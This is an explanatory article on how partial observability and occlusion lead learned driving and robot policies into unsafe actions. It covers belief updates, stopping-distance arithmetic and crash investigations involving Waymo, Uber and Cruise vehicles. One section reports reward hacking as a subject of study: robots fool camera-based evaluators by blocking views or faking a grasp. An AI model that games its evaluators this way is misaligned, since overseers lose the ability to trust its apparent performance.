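# Partial observability and occlusion as causes of unsafe behaviour in learned control policies

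## What does it mean for a controller to see only part of its environment?

An environment is partially observable when a controller must act without access to all the facts that determine what happens next. Machines that move through the world almost always face this problem. Their cameras and laser scanners register, with some error, only the surfaces in front of them at one moment, so they miss what stands behind those surfaces, what happened a minute ago, and what a nearby person intends to do. Mathematicians and control engineers developed a general model of the problem from the 1960s on, and AI researchers later adopted it. The problem has become a practical safety question now that neural networks steer cars and move robot arms.

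A car is driving towards a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian may be standing behind the van, about to cross. The car's sensors cannot detect anything behind the van, so they produce the same readings whether or not someone is there.

### State, observation, history and policy

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, whether or not the controller can see it. On this street it includes the position and speed of the car, the position of the van, whether there is a pedestrian and, if so, the pedestrian's position, speed and intention. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a description is a state if, once it is known, also knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. This is the Markov property, which gives several of the abbreviations below their "M".

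An *observation* is what the sensors report at one moment. The *history* is the full record of observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. A *policy*, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Here it is usually a neural network, a function with many numbers that training adjusts.

*Aliasing* occurs when two states give the same observation but call for different actions. For example, a car gets the same image of a parked van whether or not a pedestrian is behind it, but the car should slow down if there is one and could otherwise drive on.

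### The standard model

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the state and only the effects of its actions are uncertain. In the partially observable version, the POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about the state. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) compares the MDP to a frog jumping between lily pads, and the POMDP to the same pond in fog. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines the POMDP by six parts.

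| Part | Symbol | On the street with the van |
|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | Position and speed of the car; pedestrian absent, or present at some place with some speed and intention |
| Actions | $A$ | Accelerate, hold speed, brake, steer |
| Transition probabilities | $T(s,a,s')$ | Chance that state $s'$ follows when the car takes action $a$ in state $s$, for instance that a standing pedestrian steps out |
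| Rewards | $R(s,a)$ | A little for progress, a small loss for hard braking, a very large loss for a collision |
| Observations | $\Omega$ | Everything the sensors could report |
| Observation probabilities | $O(s',a,o)$ | Chance of report $o$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$ |

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This basic objective has no separate term for safety, so a collision counts only through the penalty the designer wrote into $R$. If that penalty is too small, the best policy by this measure may be one that moves faster but sometimes collides. A high reward in an experiment is therefore weak evidence about harm unless one knows what the reward included.

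*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a car near an obstacle that may conceal a pedestrian as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden part of the state consists of a binary variable for whether the pedestrian exists; the pedestrian's position, velocity and acceleration; and behavioural parameters such as aggressiveness and the distance from the car at which the pedestrian starts to move. The action is the car's acceleration, forwards and sideways.

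A POMDP also does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action does both. If the car pulls towards the middle of the road, it changes its position and gains a view behind the van, and both effects count towards the action's expected total reward.

### How a policy learns

Engineers find it very hard to write a good policy for camera images by hand, so they train one. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the two main routes. In *reinforcement learning* the policy acts, often in a simulator, and receives rewards; training adjusts its numbers so that actions which lead to more reward become more likely. In *imitation learning* an expert, such as a human driver, performs the task, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded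 actions. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary curve fitting. For steering angles and the like it minimises the average squared gap between the expert's action and the policy's:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \mu_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the number of recorded moments, $a_j$ the expert's action in state $s_j$, and $\mu_\theta$ the policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$. The formula contains no term for collisions. Whatever caution the trained policy has must come from the expert's example.

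Santana describes these methods for an agent that receives the full state $s_j$, and notes that in practice one replaces $s_j$ with the observation $o_j$, at some possible loss of performance. This replacement removes the pedestrian behind the van from the policy's input.

### Belief, and how to update it

A *belief* is a probability for each possible state, given the history. The word implies nothing mental: it is a list of numbers that sum to one. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

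$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)} .$$

The sum on the right predicts the probability of each state by updating the old probabilities according to how the world tends to change. The factor $O$ then weights each predicted state by how well it fits the new report, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the chance of a pedestrian behind the van is 0.10 at the start, spread evenly over the hidden area. Three states are enough: nobody there (0.90), somebody in the near half of the hidden area (0.05), somebody in the far half (0.05). Let the pedestrian, if there is one, stand still. The car rolls forward, the near half comes into view, and it is empty. A perfect sensor gives that report with probability 1 if nobody is there, 0 if somebody is in the near half, and 1 if somebody is in the far half. Multiplying leaves 0.90,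 0 and 0.05, which sum to 0.95, so

$$\Pr(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{near half empty}) = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.053 .$$

The clear view has roughly halved the risk and has not removed it.

Changing the assumptions shows how the other parts of the formula affect the result. If the sensor misses one visible pedestrian in ten, the near half keeps a weight of 0.005, and the result is 0.055/0.955, about 0.058. If instead the sensor is perfect but a pedestrian in the near half has a one-in-five chance of walking into the far half before the car looks, the far half has a weight of 0.06, and the result is 0.06/0.96, or 0.0625.

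*Navigation under uncertainty* (2024) shows the same shrinkage on recorded traffic scenes. The researchers assume that each hidden region holds at most two pedestrians and represent their possible positions as bell-shaped probability distributions. When nobody appears, the belief should contract to the area that was hidden a moment ago and is still hidden now. As the car passes a row of parked vehicles, some distributions shrink, others vanish, and one narrows around a pedestrian who has come into view. The researchers picked these scenes to illustrate the update, and the scenes do not measure how safely a car would drive using such beliefs.

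A belief can also change while the observation stays the same. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three look-alike squares. It tries to move east and does not find the goal, so the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries again with the same result, and they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has made the same observation three times, but it is now probably in square four and should move west.

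### Why the belief is enough

A history grows with every step, and at ten observations a second, a minute of driving adds 600 observations. The belief about the van is only three numbers. Together with the car's own position and speed, they contain everything in the history that is useful for choosing actions.

A controller can plan from its belief $b$ without the full history because the future depends on the past only through the present state, and the belief already contains everything that can be learned about that state from the history. The expected immediate reward of an action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The probability of the next observation is the denominator of the update formula, which also depends only on $b$ and $a$. The next belief follows from the current belief, the action and the new observation. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore lead to the same possible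 futures with the same probabilities, so a plan that is best after one is also best after the other.

Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. For its use in control, Kaelbling and colleagues cite Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Smallwood and Sondik (1973), *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. Monahan adds that Striebel proved the result for a wide class of control problems at about the same time as Åström. Smallwood and Sondik showed that with a finite number of steps left, the best achievable payoff is a convex function of the current state probabilities, made of flat pieces. Because the function is convex, an agent that acts optimally never loses, on average, by getting one more observation, provided that observing doesn't itself reduce the payoff. Together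 these results turn a POMDP into an MDP whose "states" are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs, which is why solving a POMDP takes much of the computation discussed later.

The whole belief is sufficient for choosing an action, but the single most likely state generally is not. If the probability that someone is there is 0.10, the most likely state is "nobody there", and a car that acted on that state alone would pass the van as if the street were empty.

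The model must also be correct. Monahan notes that POMDP theory assumes all the probabilities are known. Suppose the van stands outside a school and the true starting chance is 0.30. After the same half-view, the correct probability is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A car that started from 0.10 would update correctly and still estimate less than a third of the true risk.

### What can be missing

In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) sort the common forms of partial observability in reinforcement learning into eight categories and say that the list is incomplete. For cars and robots, a coarser grouping by cause is more useful, because the cause largely determines what could supply the missing information.

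*Occlusion* means that one object blocks the sensors' view of another object or of a region. What a controller can infer about a hidden object depends greatly on whether the object was visible earlier. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a recorded scene in which another vehicle comes to hide a road user completely. Although earlier observations had included the road user, an existing driving system, SparseDrive, dropped it once it was hidden and planned a path that crossed the one it later took. If a pedestrian has been behind a parked van all along, there is no earlier sighting, and the car has only general knowledge about streets and parked vans to go on.

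A limited field of view can also hide objects, even when nothing blocks the sensor. The sensor may point elsewhere or have too short a range. A car with only forward cameras, for example, cannot see a cyclist coming up behind it. Turning the sensor can help in this case, but not when a van blocks the view.

Other quantities cannot be read from a single frame even when nothing blocks the view. One image of a ball does not show which way it is flying. Tao and colleagues mention the Atari video games, a standard test for learning agents, where one frame is partially observable and researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as fully observable. Position can also be the missing quantity. Vernade and colleagues describe a simulated running robot whose sensors might report how fast each joint turns but not its angle, so the controller has to recover the angle by adding up the speeds over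 time.

A few frames do not help when a controller needs to know about a past event that left no visible trace, because the event may have happened arbitrarily long before them. *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (2026) gives the example of a soup that may look the same before and after somebody salts it. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) tests for this problem with a task in which a robot must press four lit buttons in a fixed order of colours. Each button lights up again on release, so the scene looks the same after a correct press as it did before.

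A controller also cannot directly observe other people's intentions. A pedestrian at the kerb in full view may wait or step out. Clues from posture and movement over several seconds reduce this uncertainty, but seldom remove it before the car has to act.

Finally, sensors make errors. The office robot that Kaelbling and colleagues describe sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. Random errors like this tend to average out over repeated readings, but errors from an outright failure do not. A blocked camera can keep reporting an empty road, and an update that assumes the camera works will count each report as evidence that nobody is there.

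### Three kinds of policy

A *memoryless policy* uses only the current observation, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$. Many current robot policies have this form, including vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) and *HeLM* (2026) start from the fact that many policies are memoryless.

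A *history-based policy*, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, uses past observations as well as the current one. It may receive a window of recent frames, or consult a separate memory store, such as the written log of events in *HeLM*. It may also use a recurrent network, which computes a running summary $m_t$ at each step from $m_{t-1}$, the last action and the new observation. What the summary keeps is learned in training. It need not be a list of probabilities, since, as Vernade and colleagues note, the history contains the same information as the belief.

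A *belief-based policy*, $\pi(a_t \mid b_t)$, consists of an estimator that updates the belief and a rule that maps the belief to an action. As the car draws level with the van, the memoryless policy receives the current image, the history-based policy also receives the earlier frames in which the near half came into view and was empty, and the belief-based policy receives the belief, 0.053.

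## How does a hidden hazard lead to a dangerous action?

Because of aliasing, a memoryless policy must do the same thing on an empty street as on one where a child is hidden behind the parked van. The best action is to continue at 25 mph if the street is empty and to stop if the child is about to step out. Slowing down may be the right choice because it is tolerable in both cases, even though it is not the best action in either.

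A policy with a memory faces the same choice if the child was hidden from the start. It can use its belief to estimate the risk, such as the 0.053 that remained after half of the hidden area turned out to be empty, but it still has to choose one speed for the car.

### Which speed fits the view?

Suppose the car travels at speed $v$ and needs a reaction time $t$ before the brakes act. It covers $vt$ in that time. It then slows at a constant rate $a$ and stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed while braking is $v/2$, so the braking distance is $v^2/(2a)$, and the total is

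$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Setting this equal to the distance $d$ that the car can see to be clear, and solving for $v$, gives the highest speed from which it can still stop in time:

$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}.$$

With a reaction time of $t = 0.2$ s and a deceleration of $a = 7$ m/s², illustrative values for a fast automated reaction and hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 5.6 m to stop from 17 mph and about 11.2 m from 25 mph. If a child appears 5.6 m ahead, the car doing 17 mph stops just short, but the car doing 25 mph travels 2.2 m before its brakes act and hits the child at about 20 mph. If the faster car took half a second to react, it would have no time to brake and would hit the child at about 25 mph.

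*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same rule to a hill crest. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle just beyond its field of view, assuming full braking that starts one planning cycle late. On the crest, $d$ is the visible distance along the road. Beside a parked van, $d$ must be the shorter distance to the first place where somebody could emerge, because a child can enter the road well inside the stretch that appears clear on camera.

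Dividing the stopping distance by $v$ gives the warning time needed to stop, $t + v/(2a)$, which is about one second at 25 mph. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of a warning matters in *OnCue*. They inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and controlled when each came into view and when it would reach the car. For each encounter, they searched a library of up to 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe one. In 61 pedestrian encounters, they found no safe manoeuvre once the pedestrian was visible, but they found at least one for a car that could see through the vehicles blocking its view.

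A simple planner that reacted only to visible traffic hit the pedestrian in all 61 encounters. When the researchers made the obstructing vehicles transparent, the collision rate fell to 7.2%. The 100% rate was nearly guaranteed, because they had selected encounters in which a very similar reference car had no safe option left. The fall to 7.2% is more informative, because it shows that seeing the pedestrian earlier would have prevented most of the collisions. A slower version of the planner, with no extra knowledge of what was hidden, collided in 11.6% of encounters. On the same roads without the pedestrian, it covered a median of 23.9 m in four seconds, compared with 40.9 m for the faster version. The researchers counted collisions directly in closed-loop tests, where the planner's own actions determine what it observes next.

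A blocked view does not always fully explain a collision, because many planners had time to react after the hazard appeared and did not. Ma and colleagues also looked at 56 collisions that another planner avoided when they cleared its view. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the hazard appeared. Their search used all road users' recorded future movements, which no real car has, so some of those manoeuvres may not have been possible in practice. But in a wider set of 484 encounters with a safe response, 85% still had one after a delay of 0.3 s.

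### Acting on the most likely state

A controller can know the risk fairly well and still choose badly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. A collision costs 1000, slowing down costs 2, and slowing down always prevents the collision. The expected cost of keeping speed is

$$0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 0 = 10,$$

against 2 for slowing. The car should slow down whenever the chance exceeds 2/1000, or 0.2%. A policy that acts as if the likeliest state were certain keeps its speed until the chance reaches 50%. Over 100 such streets its guess that nobody will step out is right 99 times on average, and it pays 1000 where constant caution would have cost 200.

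A designer can build this error into a system unintentionally. Whenever the perception software passes on only the objects it detects above some confidence threshold, the planner never receives the 1%.

Control theorists call a policy *certainty equivalent* if it treats its estimate of the state as exact and takes the action that would be best in that state. Acting on the average estimate is optimal if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the penalty grows with the square of the deviation. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, study the general case, where it is not optimal. They prove an upper limit on the loss, which depends on how large the estimation error can be and on how smoothly penalties and movements vary with the state. If nearby states have similar penalties, a small error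 does little damage. Collisions fit that condition poorly, since moving a pedestrian half a metre can change the penalty from 0 to 1000. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that a certainty-equivalent policy never accepts a penalty to gather information, because it treats its estimate as already correct.

Robot planners have a similar weakness. To save computation, many of them plan as though each action will have its most likely outcome. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) argues that this gives them no natural way to weigh an action's cost against its probability of success. It adds the expected cost of failures to the cost of the action, so that a fast planner avoids actions that are unlikely to work. The method assumes that a failed action leaves the robot where it started, able to try again. That assumption suits a robot searching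 for a cup, but not a car that might hit somebody, because a collision can't be undone.

### Losing track of something already seen

A cyclist rides past a queue of traffic and disappears behind a bus for four seconds. The policy's input is the last two seconds of video. After two seconds, that input shows the bus but no cyclist, just as it would if there had never been one. The policy's short memory caused this aliasing, since the sensors had recorded the cyclist before the bus hid them.

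This situation is common. Papais et al. estimate that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, are completely unobservable at any given moment. SparseDrive, the driving system in their example of a forgotten road user, carries information from frame to frame, but its detection score for fully hidden road users was still zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

The cause lay partly in the training data. Developers usually delete the label of any road user that returns no laser or radar points, so training never rewards a network for keeping track of one. The standard scoring then counts a correct prediction of a hidden road user as a false alarm. When Papais et al. added a component for tracking objects over time but kept the standard labels, the score stayed at zero. The added memory helped only once the labels included hidden road users.

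The effect on planned paths was noticeable but small in absolute terms. SparseDrive's plans led to a collision in 0.08% of cases on the full validation set, and in 0.163% on 600 samples where a hidden, moving road user came near the planned path. The test was open-loop, meaning the researchers compared the plans with recorded traffic and no real or simulated car drove them.

### What the training data leave out

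Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that a policy cannot learn to link a dangerous object directly to a safe action if the object is not visible in the sensor data. They tested a published driving network, TransFuser, at a simulated junction where pedestrians walk out from behind a parked truck. From three starting positions and speeds, TransFuser got through safely in 53%, 70% and 80% of trials, compared with 100%, 74% and 90% for a controller that only tracked a fixed speed. The researchers suspect that the junction differed too much from TransFuser's training scenes, so the result is consistent with their argument but does not isolate the effect of occlusion.

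A policy can still learn to slow down near parked trucks, because it can see the truck even when the pedestrian is hidden. To learn this, it needs training examples in which slowing down helps, and ordinary driving provides very few. When Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 traffic recordings, only three contained a conflict with a hidden vehicle that met their criteria. Imitation learning minimises average error, and three recordings in 33,648 barely affect that average.

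Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. If a child steps out on one pass in 10,000 and the policy trains on 5,000 passes, the chance that it never encounters the child is $0.9999^{5000}$, or about 61%. In that case, every pass has rewarded the policy for keeping its speed.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) created the missing examples artificially in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They rebuilt nuScenes streets as 3D scenes, inserted a vehicle that blocked the view, and had a pedestrian emerge from behind it 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision. In the demonstrations, a rule-based expert always slowed before the obstruction and braked again if somebody appeared. In an initial open-loop test, the share of planned paths without a collision rose from 26% to 58% for the driving model AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for another model, ReCogDrive.

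Most of the gain came from slowing down before the pedestrian was visible. The score for braking once the pedestrian appeared stayed low, rising from 0.09 to 0.12 for AutoVLA and from 0.05 to 0.19 for ReCogDrive. The models had mostly learned to be careful near the obstructing vehicle, which was in plain view.

This caution can go too far. Luo and colleagues' training data paired each scene containing a pedestrian with the same scene without one. When they left out the empty scenes, ReCogDrive avoided collisions in 94% of cases, compared with 75% when it was trained with them. But its progress score on empty streets fell from 0.67 to 0.22 because it braked almost everywhere. A third model avoided collisions in 97% of cases before any extra training, mainly because it hardly moved, so a low collision rate alone doesn't show that a policy is driving carefully.

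In closed-loop tests, AutoVLA originally hit the pedestrian in 36% of runs. The rate rose to 75% after the training that had improved its planned paths, then fell to 12% after further training in which its own driving determined the images it received. ReCogDrive's rate fell from 44% to 10% after the first stage of training and to 5% after the second. On a test track with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy, the original ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials and the first-stage version in four of five. The first-stage version was travelling at 2.9 m/s when the dummy appeared, compared with 4.0 m/s for the original. The version that had done best in simulation passed safely in only two of five trials, but five trials are too few to rank the versions.

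Ma and colleagues trained a planner called LatentDriver on demonstrations of safe responses to hidden hazards. Its collision rate was 24%, compared with 78% for a version trained on ordinary recordings alone. To see how much of this improvement came from lower speed, they slowed the ordinary version until it covered the same distance as the demonstration-trained version on streets without the hazard. Slowing down alone achieved 57% of the reduction in collision rate, so the demonstrations had also taught LatentDriver something about when to respond.

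### Rewards computed from a partial view

A gap in what the evaluator sees can be as harmful as a gap in what the policy sees. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) imagines a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn the reward by closing its eyes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand, trained on people's comparisons of video clips, that learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the evaluators had a single viewpoint. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines that made depth easier to judge. In a small grid world in *MONA* (2025), an agent pushes a block in front of the camera that monitors its task, which lets it collect the reward more than once. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that under certain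 conditions, training on the judgements of people with a partial view always produces policies that inflate their apparent performance, take extra steps to make a good impression, or both. Rising success rates can hide the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot to open a drawer using a reward model that scores camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9, because opening any drawer looked like progress.

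### When every frame is complete

A policy can face a hidden variable even if nothing blocks its view. For example, a car trained only on dry roads may come to a dark, shiny surface. Its camera captures the whole surface, but the policy could not have learned from its training data whether this appearance means wet asphalt or new asphalt. It therefore lacks the value of $a$ in the stopping formula. If $a$ is 3.5 m/s² instead of 7, the stopping distance at 25 mph grows from 11.2 m to about 20 m.

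Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give this problem a precise form, the *epistemic POMDP*. Let $D$ be everything the agent encountered in training. Many environments $M$ are consistent with $D$, and $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of each. At the start of an episode, chance picks one environment from this distribution, and it stays fixed until the end. The agent observes the complete state $s$ within that environment but not which environment it is in. The full state of the problem is therefore the pair $(M, s)$, and the observation is only $s$. If the starting assumptions about possible environments are right, a policy's expected reward in new conditions equals its reward in this POMDP:

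$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$.

Their example of a robot zookeeper shows how this affects the choice of action. The robot has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map, which it has learned to do perfectly for the zoos in its training set. Ordinary training therefore favours the map. In new zoos, looking is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of maps. Looking through the windows, like slowing down beside the van, is the right choice only because the agent doesn't know everything.

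Standard reinforcement learning also tends to produce policies that repeat their mistakes. In a guessing game that Ghosh and colleagues built from images of clothing, the agent loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose an unfamiliar image is a T-shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and the game stops after 100 guesses. A policy that always gives the likelier answer loses 100 points whenever the image is a coat, or 20 on average. A policy that remembers its first guess and switches if it was wrong loses 0.2 on average. The best policy without memory chooses each label at random, in proportion to the square root of its probability. It guesses "T-shirt" two times in three and loses about 0.8 on average. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) similarly describes an agent in an unfamiliar maze that walks into a wall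 and then keeps walking into it.

In a larger test, Ghosh and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested them on new levels. Their method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises disagreement with a combined policy. It scored higher than a standard algorithm, PPO, in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than that of the untrained policy, which moved at random. These scores measure reward in games, where walking into a wall only wastes time.

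## What have crashes of automated vehicles shown?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulation or recorded data. Crash investigations deal with real injuries, and a few have reconstructed what information a car's software had in the seconds before impact. Two US agencies carried out most of the investigations below. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls.

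These crashes are weaker evidence about learned policies in particular, because the cars' software mixes trained networks with hand-written rules and the companies have disclosed little about how the parts work together. Investigators also study only events that ended in a crash, so a handful of cases cannot show how often a partial view leads to harm.

### A child between queued cars

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles had queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in daylight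 on a dry road. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, causing minor injuries.

The missing information was that the girl was behind the queued vehicles. The queue was on the taxi's left, so she must have crossed most of the taxi's width before it hit her. If the taxi had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

The speed limit at that point, in a school zone, was 25 mph. A neighbouring school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

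NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation five days after the crash, described a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The difference between a double-parked SUV and a queue of cars matters for judging the taxi's speed, because a queue outside a school at drop-off time has several gaps and a child may get out of any car in it. On the other hand, the girl was not where a driver would most expect a child to cross. Police said she was outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

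### Reacting fast or slowing in advance

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo argues that its car reacted faster than a person could have. The company says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it has about an eighth as much at 6 mph as at 17 mph, and about two thirds as much at 14 mph.

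The comparison appears to assume that the human driver would also start at 17 mph. If so, it tests how quickly each would react, but not whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. NHTSA is asking whether the car approached with "appropriate caution", given that it was so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver could have slowed down because of those signs, even without seeing the girl.

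The stopping-distance formula suggests that a slightly lower speed would have been enough to avoid the collision. With the same assumed reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph before contact has about 5.1 m between detection and impact. From 16 mph it could just stop in that distance, and from 15 mph it would stop about half a metre short of the girl. This small reduction is enough because a car braking this hard needs only another half metre to stop from 6 mph. Waymo's statement gives no detection distance, so the 5.1 m is an estimate, but a reaction time of 0.5 s or weaker braking at 5 m/s² also gives a safe speed of about 16 mph.

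Fast braking therefore probably made the girl's injury less severe, and a slightly slower approach would probably have prevented the collision. Slowing down also prevented most collisions in the simulations by Ma and colleagues, although progress was slower.

An outside expert quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* noted that Waymo's cars obey school-zone limits, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done more harm. But 25 mph was legal where the girl crossed, so obeying the limit does not establish that the taxi's speed was right. It is also unclear why the taxi was doing 17 mph. Its software may have been allowing for the school, or the car may still have been accelerating after turning the corner. Some planners instead compute a speed from what each hidden region could contain.

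The NTSB has not published a probable cause. NHTSA's investigation had no reported outcome as of 9 November 2026, when *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, mentioned it.

The same story reported a new NHTSA inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations under review happened after the company said the update was complete. In one earlier incident in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. A stopped school bus is a visible sign that children may be hidden behind it, and the law sets out how drivers must respond. NHTSA has not yet established why the cars still passed the buses.

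### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her in time. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph, according to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

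The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions from before the change to predict the object's path. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

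The software changed the woman's class repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
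| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

After most of these changes, the software had no velocity for her, so it made the same prediction for a woman walking towards the car's lane as for a stationary object. This is aliasing, caused here by a programming rule that discarded measurements the sensors had already made.

The goals the software assumed were also a problem. Even when it had some tracking history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

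The car had room to stop for much of this time. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 m (243 feet) away, and it needed about 33 m to stop, given the reaction time and braking assumed above. The software did not predict a collision that called for emergency action until 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule then held back braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

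The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture, so discarding the history was one of several failures.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much keeping the history contributed.

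### A pedestrian under the car

A car can also lose track of somebody after hitting them. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise (2024) commissioned and released a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

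The taxi had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a crash, but its planning did not account for that possibility. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to that collision. To avoid contact completely, it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about when she landed in its lane. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at about 18.6 mph.

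The second movement had a different cause. Just before impact, the woman was lying on the road, largely hidden from the laser scanners that supplied the collision-detection system. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. From this, the system placed her beside the taxi and classified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side collision, it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop, so the taxi moved again.

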